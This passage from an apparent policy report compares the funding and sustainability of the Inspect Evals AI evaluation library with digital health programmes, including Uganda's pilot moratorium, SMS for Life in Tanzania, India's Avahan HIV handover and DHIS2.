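AI also does some of the routine work on the library. The maintainers have written instructions for coding agents to repair failing tests and look for quality problems across the collection, and an AI model reviews proposed changes first. People still have to review and test AI-written code before submitting it. Using AI could make maintenance cheaper than the 2025 budget suggests, though someone still has to decide whether a repair has changed what a test measures.

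### Who is responsible for the library

Neither the register's documentation nor the contribution guide gives the library's current budget, staff numbers or backlog. In an undated online comment, Jay, its head of technology and standards, wrote that Arcadia Impact ran the library under contract to AISI. Jay also wrote that a restructure was under way, and was unsure about hiring. Another organisation, Generality Labs, now maintains the template for new evaluations.

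In June 2026 AISI was still promoting Inspect Evals as the companion to its own framework, and the code is in the British government's GitHub account. But in autumn 2025 its maintainers worked for a separate organisation on a three-month contract. AISI was acting as the library's main customer, not its institutional owner.

Because the library is free, users other than AISI had little reason to help fund it. CAISI and METR could run the evaluations whether or not they contributed, and they benefited from every repair that AISI financed. When AISI cut back, none of the big organisations on Arcadia Impact's list of users replaced the lost funding. Their use of the library did help indirectly, because Nanda cited it as a reason to donate.

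The larger funder that Hobbhahn and Nanda hoped for may since have appeared, but other evaluation funding still tends to go to new work. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) argues that AISI, CAISI and the European Union's AI Office need outside expertise to do their basic jobs. Founders Pledge's three evaluation grants, worth $763,000 in total, went to new tests of whether models manipulate people and to a public dashboard of evaluation results.

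Some individual programmers have even less security than the library's team. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, one contributor reports that Meridian Labs, a company that helps develop the framework, based parts of two software packages on the contributor's work. The contributor also asks for another $10,000 to cover the next month.

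## Health pilots that ended: the wider record and SMS for Life in Tanzania

Short contracts like those behind Inspect Evals are common in digital health too. *Availability of published evidence on coverage, cost components, and funding support* (Kaburi, Harries and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 projects that used phones or computers to track infectious diseases in Africa between 2003 and 2022. Grants paid for about three-quarters of them. All the grants ran for less than four years, and half ran for 16 months or less.

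Many digital health projects never grew from small trials into routine services, a pattern people in the health sector call "pilotitis". Huang, Blaschke and Lucas (2017) write in *Beyond pilotitis* that the word expresses frustration with the constant effort to prove that narrow projects work in small populations.

### Pilots in Uganda and elsewhere

Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health*, date the boom in pilots to about 2005–2010. Most set out only to show that an idea could work. Their designers gave little thought to what national use would require, such as software that could handle millions of records instead of hundreds, lasting funding and a way to exchange data with other systems. The pilots brought in new technology faster, but they mostly left stand-alone systems and little evidence of their effect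 on health services.

Uganda became the standard example of health pilots that did not expand. According to Tomlinson, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (2013), in *Scaling Up mHealth*, about 23 of 36 mobile-health projects there in 2008 and 2009, or 64%, did not get past the pilot phase. This figure does not separate projects that ran out of money from projects that did not work. It was also published within about five years of the projects, so some may have expanded later.

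Some of those projects probably should have stopped. Tomlinson and colleagues worried that mobile-health projects would expand on too little evidence. Before a project expanded nationwide, they wanted two good trials under controlled conditions and two under ordinary ones, research on whether other people could deliver the service as designed, and data on its cost. No mobile-health project met that standard.

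The pilots' own reports gave ministries little help in choosing which systems to expand, because they were all favourable. In the review by Kaburi and colleagues, 24 of 32 project sites were running pilots, and the people running them reported some success in every case and recommended expansion. Only 8 of the 29 reports gave a figure for software maintenance, so a ministry would often not have known the cost of keeping a system either.

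### Uganda's halt in 2012

In January 2012, Uganda's health ministry ordered a halt to projects, but accounts differ on whether the order covered all projects or only new ones. Kaburi and colleagues write that the director general of health services told all projects to stop immediately. Zere, in an article for the Ugandan health-rights organisation CEHURD, describes a halt to new projects, which would need the ministry's approval until it had written a policy. *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda’s eHealth environment* also limits the halt to new activities. The narrower version is probably right, because Zere cites the order by its reference number.

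The ministry wanted to know who would own each system and how it would keep going. It also wanted new systems to exchange data with existing ones and follow national rules. McCann (2012), in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, welcomed the moratorium within weeks. McCann, who had worked in Uganda, thought it attracted aid projects partly because it was convenient, with good phone coverage, a comfortable capital and severe need in the north.

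A ministry can set such conditions because it controls what happens in public clinics. No one has equivalent control over AI safety benchmarks, which anyone can publish. Even in Uganda, the halt did not resolve the problem, and ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, reports that the government later announced another halt.

There are signs of improvement more widely. *E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan Africa and Low-Resource Settings* cites a World Health Organization finding that pilots were becoming rarer and large projects more common. DHIS2, health data software that ministries run and a university maintains, did become routine in many countries.

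### How many African health programmes last

Three systematic reviews, which search the literature by fixed rules, have examined whether African health programmes of all kinds last. *Toward the sustainability of health interventions implemented in sub-Saharan Africa* (Iwelunmor, Blackstone and colleagues, 2016) covered papers published up to May 2015. *Sustainability of Donor-Funded Health-Related Programs Beyond the Funding Lifecycle in Africa* (Ilesanmi and Afolabi, 2022) covered papers from 2015 to 2021 that defined sustainability. Nwaozuru and colleagues updated the first review in 2025.

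| Review | Size | Programmes that lasted | When researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwelunmor and colleagues | 41 papers, 26 countries | No overall count | Before 12 months in 18 papers, after more than three years in 10 |
| Ilesanmi and Afolabi | 9 studies, 10 countries | 7 of 9 | Within two years in 4 studies, after more than five years in 1, not stated in 4 |
| Nwaozuru and colleagues | 22 programmes, 12 countries | 6 lasted, 3 partly lasted, 6 did not, 7 unclear or not reported | Median of 1.75 years after the programme |

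The 2022 review has the most hopeful result but is the least reliable. It is very small, and researchers assessed two of its seven successes in the year the project ended. It also shares three programmes with the 2025 review, and their findings match for only one of them.

One of the disputed cases is a family-planning programme in Nigeria. Ilesanmi and Afolabi count it as sustained and note that its effects lasted for up to two years, but Nwaozuru and colleagues mark it as not sustained. Both could be right if people went on using contraception after the programme's outreach events stopped.

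Between 6 (27%) and 13 (59%) of the 22 programmes in the 2025 review were fully sustained, depending on how many of the seven with unknown outcomes lasted. Some of the known outcomes are also doubtful. Researchers assessed three of the six successes and at least two of the six failures at the end of the programme or just afterwards. The review's table lists a village health worker scheme in Nigeria as not sustained, but according to the text, a broader community health programme absorbed it.

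Nwaozuru and colleagues also write that nearly 50% of studies are "not sustained following initial implementation". This figure comes from their introduction, not their results, though it could be mistaken for a finding about health programmes in Africa. They cite three works for it, on managing clinical knowledge, how long research takes to reach cancer care, and waste in medical research. None of these is a count of African health programmes. About half may still be a fair guess, but these citations do not establish it.

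The published counts probably make programmes look more durable than they are. A programme that researchers check after a few months has had little time to fail. All three reviews relied on peer-reviewed papers, and there may be nobody to write one after a programme closes and its staff leave. Researchers also sometimes study a programme because it collapsed, which can bias the counts in the other direction.

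Some programmes lasted a long time. In Cameroon, 14 of the first 16 village health centres opened by a church-sponsored programme were active 17 years after the first one opened. Researchers returned to two Ugandan districts more than ten years after a water and sanitation project had ended and found that the number of boreholes in one district had grown from 21 to 320. Other donors or the government may have paid for many of the new ones, but the service clearly hadn't collapsed.

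A programme can also survive in part. After the Swiss Red Cross stopped funding eye care in Ghana, consultations in district hospitals were more likely to become routine than the programme's other activities, and eye screening in schools was the least likely. This is probably because consultations fitted the work hospital staff already did, while school visits needed extra time and transport.

The reviews repeatedly link programme survival to community involvement and a good fit with existing services. Nwaozuru and colleagues found 16 studies that cited community involvement as a help and 13 that cited lack of funding as an obstacle. These numbers count how often researchers mentioned a factor and don't measure how much difference it made. None of the reviews compared programmes on short grants with similar ones on long grants, and the same comparison is missing for AI benchmarks.

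### How SMS for Life worked

SMS for Life, a Tanzanian system for reporting stocks of malaria drugs, got well past the pilot stage but still closed. The idea came from a 12-week project in Basel, where 20 students studied drug supply in Africa for the Swiss drug company Novartis and IBM. The two companies then developed it with Google and Roll Back Malaria, an international partnership.

Once a week, one trained health worker in each clinic texted the clinic's stock of five items: quinine and four colour-coded forms of artemisinin combination therapy, the standard malaria treatment. The system sent automatic reminders, and workers who replied within 27 hours received phone credit worth about $0.70. District medical officers, the health ministry and the donors got a weekly summary. The designers assumed that managers who saw a shortage would move drugs from another clinic or ask the national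 supplier, the Medical Stores Department, for an emergency delivery.

The pilot succeeded, and in 2011 the system expanded nationwide to more than 5,000 facilities. Sant Fruchtman, Mbuyita and colleagues (2021), in *The complexity of scaling up an mHealth intervention*, found that the system worked reliably at that scale and that health workers liked it. It provided weekly data from rural clinics when such data was rare.

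The health ministry had agreed in writing to take over management and costs in January 2012, but it asked for more time as the date approached and again a year later. The Swiss government's development agency and the nonprofit Medicines for Malaria Venture had paid for the start, and Medicines for Malaria Venture agreed to continue until the end of March 2013. From April 2014, the money came from a grant to the Tanzanian government from the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Sant Fruchtman and colleagues do not explain who paid in the year between.

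An interviewee from the mobile phone operator recalled that "every year it was necessary to go back and find a new funder." The ministry never added the cost to its own budget, and the programme ended in 2015 without a final evaluation. The agreement had set a date for the government to take over, but the programme lacked the preparation that went into Avahan, an HIV programme in India that a foundation handed to the government.

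### Why it ended

Sant Fruchtman and colleagues examined 61 documents and interviewed 28 people, including health workers, ministry officials, donors and the programme's managers. Most interviewees thought the programme closed mainly because the system cost too much for a single disease. Officials found it hard to justify spending so much on the supply of malaria drugs and not on other medicines.

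The system also did not exchange data with the national health information system, and its servers were in the United Kingdom, which caused political difficulties. The user interface did not change between 2009 and 2015, even though Tanzania changed its treatment policies and reorganised its drug supply during the rollout. Each clinic had only one trained person and often stopped reporting when that person left.

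Political support faded as well. Officials who had championed the pilot moved to other posts, and their successors had different priorities. Soon after the national rollout, other donors brought in a rival system, ILS Gateway, which also used text messages but covered 20 products. Although the two were supposed to complement each other, clinics had to use several reporting systems, which often gave contradictory results.

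The most basic problem was that reports of shortages often led to no action. Interviewees gave several reasons:

- The Medical Stores Department often said it had no drugs to send, usually because of delays in buying them.
- Districts lacked transport to collect drugs or move them between clinics.
- Clinics with spare stock kept it because they didn't trust the next delivery to arrive.
- District leaders did not feel responsible for the programme and made little use of its data.

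The designers had left out some of the people best placed to act. District pharmacists, who forecast and order drugs, were not involved in the design, and the system did not include the Medical Stores Department. A malaria programme official added that nobody wants to hear about shortages they can't fix. AI evaluations could run into the same problem if nobody has to act on a worrying result.

Shortages of malaria drugs became less common, especially from 2014. But most interviewees attributed this to changes in purchasing, such as allowing clinics to buy drugs directly, rather than to SMS for Life.

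These explanations date from after the programme closed, and nobody can test which cause was decisive. One of the paper's authors worked for Novartis, which helped create the system, although the paper is quite critical of the programme. A longer grant alone probably would not have saved SMS for Life. Donors extended their support more than once, and in that time nobody fixed the problems an outside evaluation had identified in 2013.

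Tanzania also still had stock data after SMS for Life closed. The government had adopted a national plan in 2013 to bring its overlapping systems together, and it introduced an electronic system for managing medical supplies more generally. Interviewees said some clinics still stored drugs better because of the SMS for Life training. Closing one of two similar systems may have been sensible, even if the one that closed had the better technology.

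### What it cost

An audit for the Global Fund put the cost of SMS for Life at $600,000 a year. That fits the programme's own reports, which ranged from $47,000 to $55,300 a month. For 5,000 facilities, the annual cost of each one was:

$600,000 ÷ 5,000 = $120

This is about $2.30 per weekly report. If every worker had always replied on time, the phone credit would have cost about $182,000 a year, or 30% of the total. The whole system cost less than 0.5% of the value of the medicines and supplies that pass through Tanzania's public supply chain each year, which is roughly $130 million.

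That seems cheap next to the whole supply chain, but one researcher described the government's choice as paying more than $500,000 a year for the system or spending the same money on drugs. The audit put the cost of a rival system, ILS Gateway, at $60,000 a year. SMS for Life cost $120,000 a year for each product it tracked, compared with $3,000 for ILS Gateway. This comparison is rough because Sant Fruchtman and colleagues do not say how many clinics ILS Gateway reached.

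Nobody had worked out the full costs of SMS for Life or compared its value for money with that of ILS Gateway. The programme's managers called SMS for Life very low-cost and said it needed no maintenance or technical support, while policymakers thought it was expensive. Most interviewees considered it more reliable than ILS Gateway, which users also found harder to operate. ILS Gateway, the cheaper system, may therefore have produced worse data, but without a comparison the ministry could not tell whether any difference in quality was worth $540,000 a year.

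### Short grants with lasting results

A more recent programme shows that short grants can have lasting results. The health nonprofit Vital Strategies runs the Global Grants Program, which gives up to $100,000 for 12 to 15 months to improve public health data. The nonprofit's *Data for Health Global Grants Program* reports $16 million committed to 156 projects in 60 countries.

*Demystifying Sustainability* (Congdon and Tabac, 2026) describes interviews with the leaders of 17 project teams in Africa and Latin America. In Paraguay, a study of which diseases cause the most harm influenced national health insurance policy and led to a list of priority conditions for coverage. In Gombe State, Nigeria, digital birth registration made the registrars' daily work easier. A civil registration project in Malawi benefited when an official who had helped plan it became Secretary of Health and could make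 decisions about it quickly.

Other projects did not last. A government official in Lagos, Nigeria, said that a product still existed but that nobody used it. In Côte d'Ivoire, a team tested a tool for verbal autopsy, which uses interviews with relatives to establish a probable cause of death. The results were good, but a single round of data did not persuade the government to include the tool in the national health plan.

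Support from senior officials made the most difference, according to Congdon and Tabac. They attribute 48% of the reported successes to it and 52% of the reported problems to its absence. Interviewees from the African projects also mentioned 25 times that they had too little time to make the work part of government routine. Congdon and Tabac advise funders to give pilots more time and to plan for small running costs, such as internet access and web domains, until a government agency can pay them. They also suggest keeping a project formally open after the money ends, because officials tend to turn their attention elsewhere once it closes.

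Both authors help run the programme, and they do not say how many of the 17 projects lasted. Those 17 are also only about a tenth of all the projects. Some of the grants were less isolated than their short length suggests. Vital Strategies' *From Finding Hidden Homicides to Addressing Regional Health Disparities* explains that the first round went to countries the wider initiative had already supported, and that these projects built on the earlier work.

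What the grant produced probably matters as well. Paraguay's study could influence policy without any upkeep, whereas digital birth registration needs working equipment and trained staff every day. A one-year grant is enough for a study that officials are ready to use, but a system needs someone to pay its running costs after the year ends.

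## Avahan: handing an HIV programme in India from a foundation to the government

Between 2009 and 2012, India's government took over Avahan, an HIV prevention programme that the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation had begun in 2003. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Amaltas Consulting in New Delhi followed the transition as it happened. Bennett, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders*, found that core services held up for at least six months. They knew of no other evaluation that had tracked a donor's handover in real time.

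The foundation's staff also published their own account, *How the Avahan HIV prevention program transitioned from the Gates Foundation* (Sgaier, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2013). The two accounts largely agree, but they are not fully independent. Sara Bennett, who led the outside evaluation, and Neeraj Dhingra, an official in the government department that took over Avahan, co-wrote both.

### The programme and the agreements

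Avahan worked in six states with the people at highest risk of HIV: about 200,000 female sex workers, 80,000 men who have sex with men and transgender people, and 20,000 people who inject drugs. The foundation paid large nonprofits, known as state lead partners, which paid local organisations to run the projects. Peer educators, mostly from the same communities, handed out condoms and talked to people about their health. The projects also treated sexually transmitted infections, organised social events and helped people who had been attacked or arrested. *The cost of safe sex* cites an estimate that Avahan prevented up to 600,000 infections in its first decade.

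Most accounts put the number of local projects at about 200. There were originally 136, according to *From me to HIV* (Rodríguez, Tripathi and colleagues, 2015), but many split in two around the time of the transition because the government generally limits a project to 1,500 people and prefers each one to serve a single group.

The foundation planned its exit early. In 2005, Avahan's advisers and partners were discussing a transfer to the government, and in 2006 the foundation and the government signed a first memorandum. A second memorandum, in 2009, set out a timetable and each side's duties.

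SMS for Life in Tanzania also had a written agreement with a date in it, but the Indian government was much better placed to keep its promise. By 2009 it was already running about 1,200 projects of the same kind. Its national AIDS programme had a budget of $2.5 billion, about two-thirds of it for prevention. A third of the prevention money, roughly $550 million, was for high-risk groups. Avahan's staff had also helped write the programme's detailed guidelines, so the rules their projects would have to follow drew partly on their own experience.

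Many of the local organisations continued to do much the same work. State AIDS agencies, which carry out the policy of the National AIDS Control Organisation (NACO), took over their contracts and supervision.

### The first round

About 10% of the projects moved to the government in April 2009, and the transfer went badly. Preparation had started only one to three months earlier, and in some places people were still debating which projects to include just before the transfer. The partners had adjusted budgets and staffing to government rules, but they had not worked out how a project would pay its bills in the first few months. Government contracts often arrived months late, and projects ran short of money and condoms.

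*Management practices to support donor transition* (Bennett, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) also describes a good deal of ill feeling. NACO had inspected the projects before accepting them, and an official in Karnataka recalled that some of the reports were "pretty depressing". An official in Maharashtra was unhappy to hear project staff compare the transition to an arranged marriage.

Nobody was assigned to manage the handover, and Avahan's budget included no money for it. The partners had not agreed whether the lead partners could keep helping afterwards, and in one state the government agency told the lead partner to stop. Peer educators were often the last to hear about the handover. One in Karnataka learned of it when there was no more food or drink to offer visitors.

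### What changed in 2011 and 2012

The second round came two years later and covered about 20% of the projects. By then each lead partner had hired a transition manager, the foundation had appointed one at national level, and the work had a budget. Preparation began six months ahead on average. In Karnataka and Maharashtra, projects built up reserves of condoms, medicines and sometimes money to cover late deliveries. The lead partners and state agencies also agreed in advance what help the projects would get afterwards.

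For the last round, in 2012, Avahan turned these steps into a standard timetable because 70% of the projects were moving to the government at once.

| When | What the partners did |
|---|---|
| About 12 months before | Agreed a plan with milestones, set criteria for choosing projects, and began matching contracts, budgets and staffing to government rules |
| 6–12 months before | Moved projects to the government's reporting system |
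| 3–6 months before | Held a practice inspection, then a joint one with the government |
| 6, 3 and 1 months before | Trained staff |
| 1–2 months before | Signed an agreement on later support, with a budget and a list of tasks |
| At the handover | Kept a cash reserve in case government payments were late |
| Afterwards | Made joint monthly visits and gave the agreed support |

In practice, preparation for the 2012 round started nine months ahead on average, and some staff received training only a month before. Some of those involved thought the round was too big and that more projects should have moved in 2011. One person at a lead partner said that problems came up during the transition that planning had not covered.

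Pay was the hardest thing to adjust, because government salaries were typically lower. One lead partner in Maharashtra cut salaries to the government level two years early. It expected mass resignations, but fewer people left than it had feared. In Tamil Nadu, the lead partner persuaded the state agency to pay experienced staff more.

Among project managers, 79% in the 2011 round and 93% in the 2012 round agreed that the transition had gone smoothly. They answered about a year later, when the government was paying them, so they may have been a little generous. But the interviews also suggest that the process really did improve, and that the failure in 2009 had one unexpected benefit. The foundation had gone ahead in poor conditions, which convinced everyone that it would leave on schedule.

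### How the evaluators measured readiness

The evaluation began too late to survey the 2009 round. For the later rounds, the researchers surveyed 80 projects in the four southern states just before their handover to the government. The sample included all 27 projects from 2011 and a random sample of 53 of the roughly 155 from 2012. The researchers returned to 70 projects about a year later. They also did 15 case studies across all three rounds, with 83 interviews and 45 group discussions.

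Ozawa, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *The Avahan Transition*, turned the first survey into a score for transition readiness. They rated each project 0, 1 or 2 on 21 questions and kept the 15 that went together best, so the maximum was 30. The questions covered three things:

- **Capacity:** for example, whether the project sent people to government clinics for HIV tests, and whether they got there.
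- **Alignment:** whether its budget and reports followed government rules.
- **Communication:** whether staff knew about the transition and had contributed to the plans.

The average was 24.3, so most projects were well prepared by this measure. However, on one question a project lost points if it was not yet getting its medicines through the government, even when the reason was that it had sensibly built up a reserve.

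The researchers measured results using two figures that both Avahan and the government recorded. Before the transition, peer educators reached about 74% of the people on a project's list each month, and projects gave out about 38 condoms per person. Neither figure changed significantly in the following six months. Ozawa and colleagues' abstract reports that services were sustained "(p<0.01)", but that p-value only tests whether the averages differ from zero. The estimated changes are better evidence, because they were tiny and, if anything, upward. Usable data existed for 55 projects on peer educator contact and 64 on condoms.

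Readiness predicted both results. For each extra point on the scale, the share of people reached was 2.5 percentage points higher and the number of condoms per person per month was 2.2 higher. Two projects three points apart on the scale, a fairly typical difference, would therefore differ by about seven percentage points in the share of people they reached.

One of the 15 questions asks how many people the project was already reaching, so the readiness scale partly measures the coverage it is used to predict. But most projects got full marks on that question, and readiness also predicted how a project's results changed after the handover, so this overlap probably doesn't explain the finding. A bigger worry is that well-run projects would tend to both prepare and perform well. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not separate the effect of preparation from that of good management,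 and they say only that their findings suggest preparation helped.

### Why institutionalization did not predict results

The researchers expected that a well-prepared project would keep Avahan's practices (institutionalization), and that those practices would keep the services going. They measured institutionalization in the second survey with 12 questions, such as whether a committee of community members oversaw the project, whether staff used data to check progress, and whether money arrived on time.

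Contrary to expectation, readiness had almost no relationship with the institutionalization score (coefficient 0.01, p = 0.91), and that score did not significantly predict condom distribution (p = 0.85) or the share of people reached (p = 0.08). The last result is close enough to the usual cut-off of 0.05 that a real link is possible.

Part of the trouble was the scale. Researchers often check whether the questions in a scale measure the same thing with Cronbach's alpha:

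α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (Σσᵢ² / σₜ²)]

Here k is the number of questions, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to one question, and σₜ² is the variance of the total score. If the answers rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the separate questions do, and alpha approaches 1. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.7. The readiness scale scored 0.73, but the institutionalization scale scored only 0.60, and some of its questions barely distinguished between projects because nearly every manager gave the same answer.

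Measurement noise could be hiding a weak relationship between the two scores, but probably not a strong one. If the alphas are a fair guide to the noise, it would shrink a correlation to about √(0.73 × 0.60), or 66%, of its true value. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.33, whereas the reported coefficient is equivalent to about 0.01.

The other explanation is that the two scales had conflicting requirements. A project had to adopt the government's budget and supply system to count as ready, but keep Avahan's flexible budgets and uninterrupted supplies to count as institutionalized. Moving to government supplies could therefore raise its readiness score and lower its institutionalization score. About half of the 12 questions also concerned things the state agency controlled, such as prompt payment, so even a very well-prepared project could do little about them.

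Ozawa and colleagues add that capable projects may have been more willing to change how they worked. No one measured the practices before the transition, so a project with a low score may not have given anything up. The result is poor evidence that institutionalization doesn't matter. The scale measured how closely a project still resembled Avahan, not how firmly the government had made the work part of its own routine.

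### What the projects gained and lost

About 70% of managers said their programme had changed significantly within a year. They liked many of the changes, but rarely the financial ones.

| Practice | Managers who saw a change (2011 / 2012 rounds) | Of those, how many thought it better |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 75% / 60% | 90% / 76% |
| Use of data for planning | 57% / 62% | 88% / 88% |
| Monitoring of peer educators | 50% / 64% | 93% / 93% |
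| Flexible management | 54% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
| Amount of money | 75% / 60% | 7% / 0% |
| Money arriving on time | 43% / 62% | 0% / 0% |

Under the government, projects could not easily move money between budget lines or carry it over to the next period. Budgets shrank for 63% of projects. Over the year, 10% regularly had cash-flow problems that affected their work, and another 44% sometimes did. About 30% ran out of condoms or medicines at some point within a few months.

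The people who used the projects were less satisfied than the managers. Rodríguez and colleagues took their title from the complaint that the projects had once been about the people and were now about HIV. Avahan's clinics had also treated ordinary illnesses, including those of sex workers' children. After the transition, most people had to go to government clinics, and the projects concentrated on HIV testing and condoms. Dances, shared meals and baby showers for transgender members mostly stopped. The tea and snacks served at the projects had cost very little, but people had seen them as a sign of respect that they seldom received elsewhere.

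Peer educators also received lower pay and a fixed travel allowance, so some in rural districts had to pay their own fares. Some outreach workers lost their rank because of new literacy rules.

Many sex workers welcomed using the same clinics as everyone else and found the staff more polite than before, but transgender people more often felt exposed there. When the researchers returned to four of the projects one to three years later, some complaints had faded and very few had got worse.

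Community organising was the part of the programme that the government was least able to take on. State agencies had little or no budget for it and didn't think they had the skills. A year after the transition, 64% of the community groups attached to the 2011 projects had found other income, compared with 45% of those attached to the 2012 projects. The steady figures for condoms and contacts do not measure this loss.

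### What happened after the first six months

Bennett and colleagues warned that Avahan was unusual because the government had money, a policy that already matched the programme, and fairly capable administrators. Within two years of the last round, the money had become unreliable.

In 2014, the central government stopped paying the state AIDS agencies directly and sent more of the money through state governments, where it was often held up. In February 2015, it cut the central AIDS budget by 22% and asked the states to make up the difference. By July, thousands of workers had gone unpaid for months, and AIDS units in three states had ordered layoffs of up to 25% of prevention staff, according to *India AIDS fight hit by funding crisis* (2015), a Reuters story published by TradeArabia. NDTV reported that during one shortage of free condoms, Maharashtra had only an eighth of what it needed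 for a month. On the afternoon of 31 December 2015, Maharashtra's AIDS agency told nonprofits to suspend their prevention projects from the next day, according to SANGRAM's *New Year Shocker NGOs see red over AIDS control bodys cost cutting*.

These reports cover the whole national programme. For a former Avahan project, the best evidence comes from Ashodaya Samithi, an organisation that sex workers run in two districts of Karnataka. Reza-Paul, Steen and colleagues reviewed its records up to 2018 in *Sex Worker Community-led Interventions Interrupt Sexually Transmitted Infection/Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* (2019). Ashodaya came through the transition well, but government funding then stopped from May 2014 to February 2015. Outreach, condom distribution and check-ups fell sharply, and HIV testing dropped by more than half. Sexually transmitted infections that needed treatment,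 which had fallen from 586 in 2005 to 5 in 2013, surged.

Services recovered when funding resumed, though infections stayed somewhat higher than before. Funding stopped again between April and September 2016, and outreach and clinic visits fell again, then recovered. Ashodaya was an unusually strong organisation that lobbied officials to restore its funding, and weaker projects may have had more trouble recovering. Some of the paper's authors worked for Ashodaya or the Gates Foundation.

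After the transition, the foundation still funded a year of support, mainly for community organising, and then a third phase of Avahan from April 2014 to December 2017. In this phase, Avahan trained community organisations in governance and fundraising and helped their members open bank accounts and claim state benefits.

Mahapatra, Walia and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining consistent condom use among female sex workers by addressing their vulnerabilities*, interviewed 2,085 sex workers from 38 of these organisations in 2015 and again in 2017. The share who always used condoms with clients fell from 80% to 78% where the organisation was strong, and from 80% to 67% where it was weak. This contrast is less reliable than it looks because only five of the 38 organisations still counted as weak in 2017, the researchers could not find or re-interview 42% of the women from the first survey, and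 the study had no control group. But the third phase cost only about $1.50 per woman per year, and it paid for the kind of work that state agencies had no budget for.

*HIV Programs for Sex Workers* reports that India now pays for most of its own HIV prevention, while many similar programmes in West Africa closed when foreign money ended. It credits the Indian government's system for contracting local organisations and the gradual rise in the government's share of the cost. None of these later studies counts how many of Avahan's 200 or so projects are still running.

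## DHIS2: health data software run by ministries and maintained by a university

Avahan had to change owners before the Indian government could run it. Ownership of DHIS2, a free software package for health data, is split instead. Each health ministry runs its own copy, and the University of Oslo maintains the software they all share. Donors have paid for much of this work for three decades. In 2025 the United States, one of those donors, abruptly cut its health aid, which showed how much of the work the ministries could continue without that money.

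### What the software does

DHIS2 (District Health Information System 2) is mainly used to collect totals. At the end of each day, week or month, a clinic counts the children it vaccinated, the malaria cases it treated and so on. Staff enter the totals through a web browser or send a paper form to the district office, where someone types them in. The software adds up the totals for each district and for the country. A district manager can then see that vaccinations at one clinic have dropped, and the ministry can check whether the same thing is happening elsewhere.

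Some countries also use DHIS2 to keep basic records of individual patients. This takes more equipment and staff time than collecting totals, because someone has to find and update a record at every visit. DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025) argues that systems that collect totals cost less to expand and maintain, so poor countries can sustain them more easily.

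### From South Africa to 76 countries

DHIS2 came out of the Health Information Systems Programme (HISP), which began in South Africa in 1994, as apartheid ended. According to DHIS2's *Our Partners*, the early funding came from Norway's development agency Norad, the University of Oslo and the Research Council of Norway. South Africa still relies on the software, which the National Department of Health's *webDHIS (DHIS2) Technical Stack Overview* (2026) describes as the national platform for managing health information.

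In an evaluation for Norad, the health nonprofit PATH (2011) put total spending on HISP at about 130 million Norwegian kroner and found that the successful deployments had local ownership and HISP staff inside the health ministries. Uganda's government has used DHIS2 as its national system since 2012, the year its health ministry halted new digital health projects. In 2013 the Global Fund and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, agreed to fund HISP jointly with Norad. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 59 countries used the software to track cases or vaccinations, and some adapted their existing systems within days.

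As of May 2026, governments in 76 countries used DHIS2 nationally, for an estimated 3.6 billion people (DHIS2, 2026). DHIS2's *HISP Centre releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a figure of 133 countries, but this seems to include smaller uses, so 76 is a better guide to how many governments depend on it. Sant Fruchtman and colleagues, who studied the failure of SMS for Life, name DHIS2 as one of the few digital health programmes that expanded successfully in poorer countries.

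### Who owns and pays for each part

| Part | Who is responsible | What they do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core software | HISP Centre, University of Oslo | Release new versions, fix bugs and security holes, write documentation | Mainly international donors |
| Local support | 24 independent HISP groups, with regional hubs in Africa and Asia | Set up and adapt systems, train ministry staff | Donors, aid organisations and governments, often through short contracts |
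| National system and data | Each health ministry | Decide what clinics report, run the system, control the data | Governments and donors, in proportions that vary by country |

The last column simplifies what happens in practice. A donor may pay the University of Oslo, which pays a local group to work for a ministry. Another donor may give a grant to the government, which hires the same group. So a contract between a ministry and a local group doesn't prove that the country's own taxpayers are paying.

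The HISP Centre's *Strategy Update 2026-2028* puts total investment in the core software since 2010 at almost $130 million, or roughly $8 million a year. Partners committed far more for 2022, but those funds also covered work to help countries use the software. DHIS2 (2022) gives the total as over $23 million, while the HISP Centre's *HISP Strategy* gives it as over $21 million. The commitments also followed a period of emergency spending. The *Strategy Update 2023-2025* reports that HISP's budget grew by half during the pandemic.

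Some of the awards are long by the standards of AI safety grants. DHIS2's *Norad and HISP continue decades-long collaboration with new 5-year agreement* (2024) puts Norad's contribution at about $10 million for 2024–2028, partly for maintaining the software. Other donors fund work on their own subjects. Wellcome, a British health foundation, is giving £4 million over three years for tools that combine climate and health data, according to DHIS2 (2026). The World Diabetes Foundation's *Strengthening Routine National Data on Diabetes Risk and Care* lists just over $1 million for 2025–2031. Grants like these can keep developers employed, but they leave less time for repairs that no disease programme has requested.

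The HISP Centre has been a formal part of the university since 2022. That gives it most of what institutional ownership requires, but its budget still depends on donors. AidData's *Development depends on data. How do we make that data more resilient?* cites DHIS2 as one of several large data programmes that universities have maintained.

### Why it has lasted

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *District Health Information System 2 (DHIS 2)* lists a licence that lets anyone use, copy and change the software for free. If the University of Oslo stopped maintaining the software, ministries could keep running their systems, but they would soon need someone else to fix newly discovered security holes.

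An open licence doesn't pay for those fixes. The HISP Centre reports that OpenLMIS, an open-source system for tracking medical supplies, is disappearing as donors withdraw, although the centre has a supply-tracking product of its own to promote. The licence also doesn't ensure that others will share the work. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) chose Oslo for an award without competition because only Oslo "can modify and share the core DHIS2 software", according to the CDC's *Notice of Award of a Single Source Cooperative Agreement* (2024). The licence allows anyone to do this, but a rival version would need its own developers and the trust of dozens of ministries, so Oslo is in effect the only maintainer.

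The evidence for local adaptation is stronger. Sant Fruchtman and colleagues cite DHIS2's ability to change with health systems as a main reason for its success, whereas SMS for Life never connected to Tanzania's national system. The pandemic was a hard test of that ability, and the ministries that adapted DHIS2 within weeks did not have to buy anything new.

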